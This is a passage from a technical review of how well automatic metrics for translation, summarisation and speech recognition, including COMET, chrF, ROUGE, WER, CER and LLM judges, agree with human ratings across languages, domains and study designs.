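chrF's lead over COMET-22 helps to explain the surprising results of the main WMT25 test. There, long and difficult texts or metric-tuned systems could have been to blame. SSA-MTE consists of single news sentences, and its translations come from general-purpose language models, Google Translate and two older open models, none of which is a likely case of metric tuning. Unfamiliar languages therefore seem to be enough to put chrF ahead, at least on single segments.

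COMET-22 starts from XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained on text in about 100 languages, few of them African. AfriCOMET has the same architecture but starts from a model trained on much more African text, and its correlation was far higher. Adding African ratings raised the correlation further for SSA-COMET, although that metric had an advantage because its training data contained the same kinds of sentences and systems as the test.

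The base model cannot be the whole explanation, because YiSi-1 also uses XLM-RoBERTa and still beat COMET-22 without being trained on ratings. YiSi-1 can match identical pieces of words in the output and the reference even if the model represents them poorly. COMET-22 compresses each sentence into a single list of numbers before comparing them, which may lose those matches.

The WMT25 metrics as a group also correlated better with human ratings for some of the 11 languages than for others. Their average Spearman correlation was 0.49 for Portuguese to Nyanja and 0.15 for Portuguese to Emakhuwa. Each translation had only one rating, so we can't tell how much of that gap comes from the metrics and how much from the raters.

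For Indian languages, trained metrics did better than overlap metrics. Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, tested 29 metrics on translations, and separately on summaries, in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Gujarati, Tamil and Telugu. Three systems translated 150 English sentences into each language, and two native speakers rated adequacy and fluency from 1 to 5. After removing the cases with the most disagreement, Kulkarni and colleagues had 2,604 translations. These are some of the Pearson correlations:

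| Metric | Kind | Adequacy | Adequacy, no outliers | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | LLM judge | 0.311 | 0.282 | 0.379 |
| MetricX-24 | Trained, reference-free | 0.311 | 0.298 | 0.375 |
| BLEURT | Trained | 0.291 | 0.289 | 0.362 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.274 | 0.241 | 0.354 |
| COMET | Trained | 0.267 | 0.255 | 0.339 |
| BERTScore | Embedding | 0.244 | 0.222 | 0.310 |
| BLEU | Overlap | 0.210 | 0.189 | 0.276 |
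| chrF | Overlap | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.266 |

The figures for BLEU and BERTScore are inflated, because each comes from the best of several versions that Kulkarni and colleagues tried on the same data (144 for BERTScore). Both still trailed the trained metrics. DeepSeek-V3's first place is less secure, because MetricX-24 and BLEURT both ranked above it on adequacy when a small number of extreme translations were excluded.

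COMET did worse than chrF on African languages and better on Indian ones. The two studies differ in their systems and rating scales, but the most likely reason is that XLM-RoBERTa, COMET's base model, was trained on text in all six Indian languages but only two of the African ones, Amharic and Hausa. Whether a metric's base model was trained on a language may therefore be a better guide to the metric's reliability than whether the language is called "low-resource".

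Among the Indian languages, the leading metrics had their highest correlations with human scores for Telugu and their lowest for Hindi. Kulkarni and colleagues call this an anomaly, since Hindi has far more training data. A simpler explanation is that the two raters agreed less on Hindi, where their average scores had a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.87 for Telugu. The Hindi translations were also the best overall, which may have left fewer differences to detect.

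When Kulkarni and colleagues added a negation to correct translations in six languages, COMET's score dropped sharply in Tamil and Telugu but hardly moved in the other four. ROUGE, which only measures word overlap, showed the same pattern. The difference is therefore probably due to the edit changing more of the text in Tamil and Telugu, not to COMET detecting negation better in those languages.

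At the system level, most of the 29 metrics ranked the systems in the same order as humans did. This is weak evidence that the metrics are reliable, because there were only three systems, and a random order would match one time in six.

### Unfamiliar domains

In *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) tested trained metrics on news, social media, online shopping and customer conversations, and called them robust to different domains. But these metrics learn from earlier WMT ratings, which often covered the same domains.

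Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, therefore tested them on summaries of biomedical papers. Linguists with medical experience produced about 25,000 MQM judgements of translations in 11 language pairs. These are some of the values of Kendall's τ for single segments, beside those for WMT's 2022 data:

| Metric | Trained on ratings | WMT | Biomedical |
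|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-MQM (2021) | yes | 0.328 | 0.249 |
| COMET-DA (2021) | yes | 0.309 | 0.284 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.304 | 0.269 |
| GEMBA, with an early GPT-3.5 model | no | 0.280 | 0.159 |
| BERTScore | no | 0.216 | 0.227 |
| BLEURT | yes | 0.214 | 0.100 |
| chrF | no | 0.151 | 0.192 |
| TER | no | 0.140 | 0.100 |
| BLEU | no | 0.134 | 0.213 |

The ranking of some metrics changed between domains. BLEURT was well ahead of BLEU on WMT's texts, but its value on the biomedical texts was less than half of BLEU's. COMET-DA replaced COMET-MQM in first place on the biomedical texts. A COMET metric was still the best in both domains, so choosing COMET-DA or COMET-22 over BLEU would have been a sound decision in either.

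It is harder to say how much the new domain hurt trained metrics, because the two columns are not directly comparable. One reason is that 72% of the biomedical segments had no errors, against 45% of the WMT ones. Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured each metric's lead over the average of BLEU, chrF and TER, assuming that a change of domain does not affect those three. COMET-22's lead shrank from 0.16 on the WMT data to 0.10 on the biomedical data.

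The assumption is doubtful, because BLEU rose by 0.08 while TER fell by 0.04. COMET-22's lead over BLEU fell by two thirds, from 0.170 to 0.056, but its lead over TER did not fall. Better references may also have helped BLEU, since Zouhar and colleagues commissioned new biomedical ones and had a second group of translators correct them. GEMBA, which was not trained on WMT ratings, lost more than any COMET metric, so such training cannot be the only reason a metric does worse on biomedical text.

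Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET to test whether more training on ratings makes a metric worse on biomedical text, as it should if such training improves accuracy on familiar text but reduces it elsewhere. Before training on any ratings, COMET had a τ of 0.118 on WMT's texts and 0.071 on the biomedical ones. One pass through WMT's direct assessment scores raised these to 0.324 and 0.282. Eight further passes through MQM scores left them at 0.323 and 0.270. Training on WMT data therefore helped in both domains, though slightly less in the biomedical one, where the MQM passes lowered τ by only 0.012.

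COMET lacked ratings from the biomedical domain. Adding 1,000 such ratings to its training data raised τ from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328. Training the base model on more biomedical text, without ratings, improved BERTScore but not COMET.

Later results do not settle how well newer trained metrics work on unfamiliar material. MetricX-24 was among the best for Indian languages and did best at detecting errors in translations from Classical Chinese, which is very unlike anything in WMT. MetricX-25 did far better than COMET-22 on African languages. But in the main WMT25 test, which included short stories and speech transcripts, MetricX-25 was no better than COMET-22 at ranking systems, and both did worse than chrF.

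### Good and bad references

Most metrics in these comparisons rely on a reference, so a poor reference can make their scores misleading. If the reference translation of "Non parliamo italiano" were mistakenly "We don't speak Spanish", BLEU would give a machine translation with the same mistake 100 points and the correct translation 59.

WMT25 provides some evidence of how much this matters, because annotators rated the references along with the machine translations, without treating them as correct. In five language pairs, the reference came out clearly ahead of every system. Four of these were English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese. In three others, the reference was mediocre. It ranked between 9th and 11th of 19 for English to Russian, between 11th and 13th of 19 for English to Chinese, and between 9th and 12th of 21 for Czech to German. Lavie and colleagues compared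 each metric's average system-level agreement in the two groups:

| Metric | Uses the reference | Change from strong to weak references |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | yes | −0.163 |
| chrF | yes | −0.152 |
| BLEU | yes | −0.151 |
| BERTScore | yes | −0.148 |
| COMET-22 | yes, with the source | −0.043 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.030 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | no | +0.137 |
| Mistral 7B | no | +0.164 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | +0.199 |
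| Command R7B | no | +0.201 |

The overlap and embedding metrics, which use only the output and the reference, lost the most. COMET-22 also uses the source, which may be why it lost less. It improved by 0.109 relative to chrF, more than its average deficit of 0.080, so it may well rank above chrF where references are weak.

The judges at the bottom of the table were not given the references, so their gains must come from other differences between the groups. The most obvious difference is language. Small language models are probably much better at Russian, Chinese and German than at Estonian, Icelandic and Egyptian Arabic. The translation systems also differ between the groups.

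The same differences could account for part of the losses. In Russian, Chinese and German, many systems translate well, and systems of similar quality are harder for any metric to rank. GPT-4.1 is a strong judge that uses no reference, so its loss of 0.030 gives a rough estimate of this effect. The loss for chrF was five times as large, so the references probably explain most of its decline. But comparing three language pairs with five others can't establish a precise figure.

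The 2026 test data have the same limitation, since WMT used only one type of reference for each language pair. References made by correcting a machine translation also keep much of the original system's wording, so an overlap metric would score that system too highly. To isolate the effect of reference quality, researchers would have to score the same translations against both a good reference and a poor one.

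## How reliable are the metrics used for summarisation?

Summaries are harder for metrics to score than translations. The best metric depends on which quality people rate and, it seems, on which systems wrote the summaries. It is still unclear whether the ranking of metrics changes between good and bad summaries, because the main studies of that question compared metrics with one another instead of with human ratings.

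For a long time, most summarisation researchers used ROUGE as their only automatic metric. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Bidimensional Leaderboards*, checked the summarisation papers from two large conferences in 2021 and found that 66% used no other.

### Why summaries are harder to score

Two good summaries of an article may select different facts, because each leaves most of the article out, whereas two good translations of a sentence have the same content. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a football report whose reference summary contains 13 short facts. A summary by BART, a neural model, contains seven of them, including the score and a player's goal record. It leaves out the manager's name and the fact that the player led the celebrations with a megaphone, but adds the stadium and the player's age.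 A reader might like both summaries equally, but a metric that compares BART's summary with the reference gives no credit for the added facts.

The reference can also be a bad summary. Many studies use news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with the bullet points published beside each article as the reference. For *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), three experts rated such references and the output of summarisation systems. On a scale from 1 to 5, the references averaged 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance. A baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article scored 4.16 and 4.14. Some references advertised other articles or included details that the article didn't mention.

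A summary can also be good in one way and bad in another. *SummEval* has separate ratings for four qualities:

- **Coherence:** the sentences build on one another instead of forming a heap of related facts.
- **Consistency:** the source supports every statement in the summary.
- **Fluency:** each sentence is grammatical and well formed.
- **Relevance:** the summary contains the important information and nothing superfluous.

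People often disagree about these qualities. Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.49 among crowdworkers and 0.41 among experts. The experts then reconsidered the ratings they disagreed on most, this time able to see each other's scores, and α rose to 0.71. Some of that gain may come from correcting mistakes and some from deferring to the majority.

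### Good summaries and bad ones

Early tests of summarisation metrics mostly used human ratings from the Text Analysis Conferences (TAC) of 2008 and 2009. By 2019, systems wrote better summaries than most of those in the TAC data, but there were few human ratings of these better summaries. *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (Peyrard, 2019) therefore tested whether the metrics at least agreed with each other on good summaries.

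Peyrard generated about 160,000 summaries of the TAC articles with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies summaries and keeps those that score best. They ranged from random selections of sentences to summaries with nearly the highest possible score on one of five metrics. The high-scoring group contained every summary that scored higher than LexRank's on at least one metric. LexRank is an older system often used as a baseline.

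On the original TAC summaries, ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, agreed fairly well with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Kendall's τ between them was 0.53, but it fell to −0.19 in the high-scoring group. Even for ROUGE-2 and JS-2, which both compare word pairs, τ fell from 0.89 to 0.28. Peyrard argued that a narrow range of scores could not explain these drops, since the high-scoring group covered 38% of the full range and the TAC summaries only 35%.

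Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, reached a different conclusion from a sample of the same summaries. They averaged each summary's scores over all the metrics, divided the range into three equal parts and computed τ within each part:

| Metrics compared | Full range | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
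| ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| ROUGE-2 and JS-2 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| ROUGE-2 and BERTScore | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

The metrics agreed less within each third than over the full range, and agreement was no lower in the top third than in the bottom third. The narrower range within each third reduces agreement, just as a narrow range lowers correlations for translations.

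The way Peyrard selected the high-scoring group may explain the negative values. A summary qualified if at least one metric scored it highly, so the group included summaries that scored high on ROUGE-2 but not on ROUGE-L, and the reverse, but excluded those that scored low on every metric. This removed many of the cases on which metrics agree. However, the second study counted only statistically significant values of τ, which probably made agreement within each third look better than it was.

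Neither study had human scores for these summaries, so neither can show which metric rates the good ones correctly. The studies give no strong reason to think that metrics are less reliable for good summaries than for bad ones.

### Which systems are in the test

*Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, by Bhandari and colleagues, introduced REALSumm, a dataset that does have human scores for newer systems. It covers 25 systems and 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Eleven of the systems are extractive, meaning they select sentences from the article, and 14 are abstractive, meaning they write new ones. The researchers listed up to 16 facts from each reference, as in the football example, and crowdworkers marked which of those facts each summary contained.

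On the older TAC data, JS-2 and the embedding metric MoverScore matched human judgements best. On REALSumm, which covers newer systems, ROUGE-2 was best overall, while JS-2 and MoverScore had correlations of only about 0.1 with human judgements when ranking the extractive systems. The TAC results were therefore a poor guide to choosing a metric for the newer systems.

The two datasets differ in more than their systems. Each TAC summary covers several articles and has several references, whereas each REALSumm summary covers one article and has one reference. The human scores in REALSumm also depend on how many of the reference's facts a summary repeats. ROUGE measures nearly the same thing, so this scoring may favour it.

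In REALSumm, the results depended on which systems were kept. When Bhandari and colleagues gradually removed the worst systems from the full set, every metric's correlation with human scores fell, and some became negative. But ROUGE-2 stayed highly correlated among abstractive systems alone, and the ROUGE metrics improved as the set of extractive systems shrank. This may be because a metric can rank systems well within each type and still favour one type over the other. The researchers ran no significance tests for this experiment because there were so few systems.

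The small number of systems also makes other results uncertain. For extractive systems, MoverScore's correlation with human judgments was 0.74 when comparing summaries of the same article, but 0.05 when comparing whole systems. With 11 systems, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.6.

### Which quality people rate

*SummEval* provides clearer evidence that the order of metrics changes with the quality being judged. These are some of the values of Kendall's τ between metrics and the experts' ratings of whole systems:

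| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Meteor | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| BERTScore, recall | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| SummaQA | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore, precision | 0.06 | −0.19 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
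| Length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

chrF was best for coherence and relevance, ROUGE-3 for consistency and Meteor for fluency. The version of a metric could matter more than the choice between metrics. For consistency, BERTScore did very well when it measured recall and worse than chance when it measured precision. Gao and colleagues found that the ranking of metrics on these data also changes with the correlation measure.

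The last row is the average length of the passages that a summary copies word for word from the article, which is not a quality metric. It was still a better indicator of consistency than SummaQA, which removes names from sentences of the article and tests whether a question-answering program can recover them from the summary. Copied sentences rarely contradict their source, so copying was a good sign of consistency among these systems, which date from 2017 to 2019. The length of copied passages would be much less useful for comparing models that nearly always write in their own words.

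The consistency column is also less certain than it looks. Of the 17 system versions for which *SummEval* gives human averages, 12 scored at least 4.8 out of 5 for consistency. Many pairs of systems are nearly tied, but Kendall's τ gives them the same weight as pairs whose scores are far apart.

### Small differences between systems

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, pointed out that tests of metrics such as ROUGE differ from everyday use in two ways. Developers compute ROUGE over a whole test set, which has 11,490 articles in the CNN and Daily Mail data, while researchers testing ROUGE usually compute it only on the 100 or so articles that have human ratings. Developers also compare systems of nearly equal quality, but the tests include many pairs that differ widely in quality.

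To remove the first difference, Deutsch and colleagues kept the human averages but computed each system's metric score over the full test set. If x is a metric score and z a human one, the test then correlates

average of x over all 11,490 articles with average of z over the 100 rated articles

Using the full test set, which had 115 times as many articles, reduced the variance of the metric averages by about 99%, as one would expect. With the smaller samples, the system rankings from two random sets of articles correlated with a τ of about 0.6 to 0.8. With the full test set, the rankings were almost identical.

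The confidence intervals for the metrics' correlations with human judgments became 51% narrower on SummEval and 16% narrower on REALSumm, on average. The original intervals were very wide. For ROUGE-2 on SummEval, the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric could have been anything from useless to excellent. Much uncertainty remains because the human rankings still rest on 100 articles. Human rankings from two samples of those articles had a τ of at most 0.8 to 0.85.

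For the second difference, Deutsch and colleagues surveyed recent papers and found that a new system typically improved on earlier ones by 0.5 points of ROUGE-1. They then computed τ only over pairs of systems whose ROUGE-1 scores differed by no more than that:

| | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| τ, all pairs | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| τ, pairs within 0.5 ROUGE-1 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pairwise accuracy, all pairs | 73% | 87% |
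| Pairwise accuracy, pairs within 0.5 ROUGE-1 | 54% | 50% |

The accuracies in the last two rows are calculated from τ, assuming no ties. By these estimates, a typical published gain in ROUGE barely helps predict which system people would prefer. ROUGE's fairly good overall correlation comes mostly from pairs of systems that are easy to rank.

Deutsch and colleagues warn that few pairs remain in the restricted test. The 16 systems in *SummEval* form 120 pairs, of which about 24 are this close. A τ of 0.08 means that ROUGE ordered 13 of them correctly and 11 incorrectly. Even if the 24 pairs were independent, chance could move τ by about 0.4 in either direction, so this result doesn't rule out the 0.45 found over all pairs. Human ratings are also least certain for systems of similar quality. The result gives reason to doubt small ROUGE gains, but it is weaker evidence that they are worthless.

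BERTScore did better than ROUGE on close pairs. On the 20% of *SummEval* pairs that BERTScore scored most similarly, its τ was 0.42, compared with 0.77 over all pairs. But each metric has its own set of close pairs, so this isn't a direct comparison with ROUGE.

### Experts and crowdworkers

The ranking of metrics can also depend on who rates the summaries. In *SummEval*, five crowdworkers and three experts rated the same summaries under the same instructions, and the two groups' average ratings were almost uncorrelated.

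Kasai and colleagues looked at 50 summaries on which experts and crowdworkers differed most. One of the researchers judged each summary good or bad, in shuffled order. The researcher judged 22 of the 25 summaries that the experts had rated much higher to be good, and none of the 25 that the crowdworkers had rated much higher. One person's opinion is limited evidence, but it strongly favours the experts.

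Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had six versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model, score the 1,600 *SummEval* summaries, and compared their scores with those of experts and crowdworkers. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts, depending on the quality being rated, and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. Making the judge 64 times larger raised its average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but barely changed its correlation with the crowdworkers.

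Random disagreement among the crowdworkers can't explain this, because one crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But the system that wrote a summary explained only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' average ratings, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. The article being summarised explained more of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, 11% to 16%. Their ratings are therefore no use for deciding which system is best, although they would pass the usual checks of agreement between annotators.

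Narayanan doesn't identify the cause of the near-zero correlation. The experts saw one another's scores in their second round and the crowdworkers did not, but that alone seems unlikely to explain it. A data error that matched the crowdworkers' ratings to the wrong summaries of each article would produce much the same pattern, and the paper's checks don't rule this out.

### LLM judges

The ranking of LLM judges also depends on which quality they rate. In Narayanan's test, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge did slightly better than the largest one on consistency (0.64 against 0.61) but much worse on fluency (0.27 against 0.43).

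*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared two newer open models with the *SummEval* experts. Gemma 3 agreed with the experts more on consistency, with an α of 0.64 against 0.53 for Qwen 3.5. Qwen 3.5 agreed with them more on the other three qualities, but on fluency α was negative for both models, at −0.42 for Gemma 3 and −0.11 for Qwen 3.5.

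The negative α may be due to the judges scoring all the summaries lower than the experts did, rather than ranking them backwards. Unlike a correlation, α also falls when a judge's scores are consistently lower than the experts'. The experts gave most of these summaries nearly full marks for fluency, but the text is all in lower case, and the prompt told the judges to look for formatting problems.

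Haldar and colleagues also trained simple statistical models to predict the experts' ratings from the judges' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a summary. For fluency, this raised α to 0.56 for Gemma 3 and 0.60 for Qwen 3.5. These activations therefore seem to contain information about fluency that the judges' scores don't reflect. But some of the gain must come from learning the experts' scale, because the statistical models trained on 1,280 expert-rated summaries and the judges had seen none. For consistency, Gemma 3's own scores were better than the predictions.

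Both studies tested new judges on old summaries, so they can't show how well the judges assess current models. Kulkarni and colleagues used more recent summaries in their study of six Indian languages. Three systems, Command R+, GPT-4o mini and IndicBART, summarised BBC articles, and two native speakers rated the results. After removing cases of strong disagreement, 2,571 summaries remained. Faithfulness here means consistency with the source, focus means leaving out irrelevant material, and coverage means including the main points. These are some of the Pearson correlations for single summaries:

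| Metric | Faithfulness | Focus | Coverage | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263 | 0.278 | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| ROUGE-2, recall | 0.258 | 0.248 | 0.279 | 0.141 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.251 | 0.289 | 0.277 | 0.233 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.248 | 0.277 | 0.257 | 0.202 |
| chrF | 0.222 | 0.240 | 0.256 | 0.120 |
| COMET | 0.214 | 0.240 | 0.251 | 0.204 |
| BERTScore | 0.208 | 0.239 | 0.251 | 0.119 |
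| xCOMET | −0.032 | −0.006 | −0.025 | −0.006 |

ROUGE-2 was the best metric for coverage and the second best for faithfulness, but it was clearly behind the LLM judges for coherence. This makes sense because counting shared word pairs can show whether a summary has the right content, but not whether its sentences fit together. ROUGE's figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of 48 versions. xCOMET, a good metric for translation, was useless here, perhaps because it counts everything a summary leaves out as an error.

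All the correlations are low, and the top metrics differ only slightly. When Kulkarni and colleagues removed extreme ratings, ROUGE-2 moved ahead of GPT-4.1 on faithfulness by 0.001. People's ratings of faithfulness, focus and coverage were strongly correlated, so the results for the three are not independent.

COMET may be a poor choice for checking facts. When Kulkarni and colleagues altered names in translations, COMET's correlation with human ratings fell substantially. The same changes to summaries hardly affected the correlation, which suggests that COMET is not very sensitive to names in summaries, even though naming the wrong person is one of the more serious mistakes a summary can make.

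As with the translations, the study's system-level results cover only three systems, so they are almost uninformative. Most metrics had a τ of 1, including LASER, an embedding method whose correlation for faithfulness was only 0.05 on single summaries. ROUGE was among the best metrics for single summaries, but it ranked one of the three pairs of systems in the wrong order and so had a τ of 0.33.

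### Human and machine summaries

A metric that ranks machine summaries well may still be unfair to human ones. Kasai and colleagues tested for this by fitting the following model to each metric's scores:

metric score = β₀ × machine + β₁ × human rating + γ + error

Here "machine" is 1 if a program wrote the text and 0 if a person did, and γ adjusts for each test example. A positive β₀ means the metric scores machine text above human text that people rated equally. β₀ was positive for most metrics in translation, summarisation and image captioning, particularly those that use references, such as ROUGE.

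Recent studies disagree about whether LLM judges have the same bias. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five language models each wrote summaries and judged those of all the others. The judges preferred the human summaries in 70% to 95% of comparisons, and human annotators also favoured them. The human advantage was clear for informativeness and faithfulness but smaller for coherence and conciseness, where several models matched or slightly beat the human writers.

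*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) analysed more than 94,000 judgements on two datasets, one of which consists of CNN and Daily Mail articles. All but one of the LLM judges preferred the machine summary to the human one more often when the two overlapped less.

The quality of the human summaries may explain the difference. If a CNN or Daily Mail reference summary is worse than the first three sentences of its article, a judge could be right to prefer a machine summary that is very different from the reference. Showing that the preference is a bias would require human ratings of the same pairs of summaries.

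## How reliable are the metrics used for speech recognition?

Transcripts are easier to score than summaries because there is usually one correct answer. Most speech metrics count mistakes, giving harmless and dangerous ones the same weight. In most tests with readers, the usual metric, word error rate (WER), has agreed with people less often than character error rate (CER), and the best LLM judges have done better than either. Little is known about whether that ranking holds for different groups of speakers.

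*Beyond Word Error Rate* (Cheng, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) surveyed 305 speech recognition papers from three years of Interspeech, a large speech conference. About 87% of them used word error rate (WER), and 180 used no other metric.

### How the counting metrics work

A program first lines up the transcript with the reference using as few edits as possible. It then counts the matching words (H, for "hits"), substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I). The reference has H + S + D words and the transcript has H + S + I. The metrics combine these counts in different ways:

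- **Word error rate:** WER = (S + D + I) / (H + S + D)
- **Match error rate:** MER = (S + D + I) / (H + S + D + I)
- **Word information preserved:** WIP = H / (H + S + D) × H / (H + S + I)
- **Word information lost:** WIL = 1 − WIP
- **Character error rate:** CER uses the same formula as WER but counts characters instead of words.

Suppose a patient says "there is some extra bleeding" and the system writes "there is um some extra bleeding". All five words match and "um" is an insertion, so WER is 1/5, or 20%. MER is 1/6, or 17%. WIP is 5/5 × 5/6, or 83%, which makes WIL 17%. The reference has 28 characters with spaces and the transcript adds three, so CER is 11%.

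Here are four transcripts of that sentence with the same WER, in percent:

| Transcript | Meaning | WER | CER | MER | WIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| there is um some extra bleeding | kept | 20 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| there is some more bleeding | kept | 20 | 14 | 20 | 36 |
| there is extra bleeding | nearly kept | 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| there isn't some extra bleeding | reversed | 20 | 11 | 20 | 36 |

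None of the metrics scores the last transcript below all the others. CER even gives it a better score than "more bleeding", because "isn't" is closer in spelling to "is" than "more" is to "extra".

WER can also exceed 100%. If someone says "yes" and the system writes "yes I did that", the three insertions give a WER of 300%, while MER and WIL are both 75%. *An Information Theoretic Measure of Sequence Recognition Performance* (Morris, 2003) proposed WIP because such results are common in noisy speech. *From WER and RIL to MER and WIL* (Morris, Maier and Green, 2004) presented MER and WIL as alternatives to WER.

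### Why their order hardly changed between speakers

In the local-accuracy experiment, these five metrics kept nearly the same order for most speakers. Deviyani and Diaz suggest this is because speech has one expected transcript and the metrics measure similar things. The formulas make the result almost inevitable, because all five scores normally get worse together when the damage removes a correct word or replaces it with a wrong one.

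The metrics can disagree when the damage affects a part of the transcript that was already wrong. If the system left out a word and the damage inserts a random word in its place, the deletion becomes a substitution. WER and MER then stay the same, which the experiment counts as an error. WIL correctly gets worse, because the transcript is longer but has no more matches. Misspelling a word that was already wrong usually changes only CER.

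Such differences favour the same metrics whoever is speaking, so the stable ranking is little evidence about metrics that compare meaning, none of which were tested. WIL and WIP have very different chi-squared statistics. The formulas cannot account for this, and it remains unexplained.

### Comparing meaning

Kim, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Distance*, proposed a metric called SemDist. A language model turns the whole reference into one embedding, r, and the whole transcript into another, t. The metric is the cosine distance between them:

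SemDist = 1 − (r · t) / (|r| × |t|)

A value of 0 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. The researchers wanted a better guide than WER to how transcription errors affect later tasks, such as working out what a user has asked a voice assistant to do.

Bañeras Roux, Wottawa and colleagues (2023), in *HATS*, tested SemDist and other metrics against the preferences of 143 French speakers. The readers saw the correct text of 1,000 sentences from radio and television, each with two faulty transcripts, and chose the better one. At least seven people judged each pair, and they were unanimous on 371 pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each metric agreed with the readers or gave both transcripts the same score:

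| Metric | Agreed, unanimous pairs | Tied, unanimous pairs | Agreed, all pairs | Tied, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 63 | 23 | 49 | 28 |
| CER | 77 | 17 | 60 | 22 |
| Phoneme error rate | 80 | 14 | 64 | 17 |
| BERTScore, best version | 84 | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| SemDist, worst version | 65 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
| SemDist, best version | 90 | 0 | 73 | 0 |

Phoneme error rate counts differences in sounds, which a program derives from the two texts.

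WER did badly largely because of ties. It gave the wrong transcript the better score on only 14% of the unanimous pairs, but the researchers deliberately included pairs with equal WER and counted every tie as a failure. With ties broken at random, WER's accuracy on the unanimous pairs would be about 75% and CER's about 86%. On all 1,000 pairs, CER would reach 71%, almost level with the best version of SemDist.

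SemDist's result also depended heavily on the language model it used. The best of six versions used a French model trained to give similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings. The worst did hardly better than WER, even though it never produced a tie.

### Characters or words

A later English dataset gave similar results. Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, collected choices from 119 people on 1,000 pairs of audiobook transcripts. When people were unanimous about a pair, WER agreed with them 75% of the time and CER 86%. The best version of SemDist was significantly better than WER but not than CER (p = 0.24), even though the researchers had tried many models and ways of extracting the embeddings.

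These percentages are not directly comparable with the French ones. One of the two English transcripts could be perfect, and any of these metrics ranks such a pair correctly if people prefer the perfect transcript. The unanimous English choices are also less reliable, because judges choosing at random would have agreed unanimously on 25% of the pairs, compared with less than 2% for the seven judges in the French study.

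CER has a clear advantage in languages where word boundaries or spellings vary. Thennal D K, Gopinath and colleagues (2024), in *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation*, give a Māori example in which writing "rorohiko" as "roro hiko" produces a WER of 40% but a CER of 4%. They also asked 20 people per language to rate four systems' transcripts of 50 sentences. These are the average rank correlations between metric and human scores for transcripts of the same sentence:

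| Language | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Malayalam | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.41 | 0.46 |

CER was ahead in all three languages, by a statistically significant margin. The lower values for Arabic may be due as much to the raters as to the metrics, since the Arabic raters agreed with one another much less than the English raters did.

CER does not always correlate better with human ratings than WER does. In *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation*, Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues (2025) had people rate 612 transcripts that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, produced from dialect speech. The correlation with ratings of meaning was −0.57 for WER and −0.56 for CER, negative because higher error rates should go with lower ratings. The study compared one system's outputs for different sentences, which is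 a different task from choosing between two transcripts of the same sentence.

### LLM judges

Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models*, had language models choose between the transcripts in the French dataset. GPT-4.1 agreed with the readers on 94% of the unanimous pairs and 79% of all pairs. Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, reached 92% and 78%. GPT-4.1 beat the best version of SemDist by only about 15 pairs on the unanimous set, but by six percentage points on the full set. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 50% on the unanimous pairs, no better than guessing.

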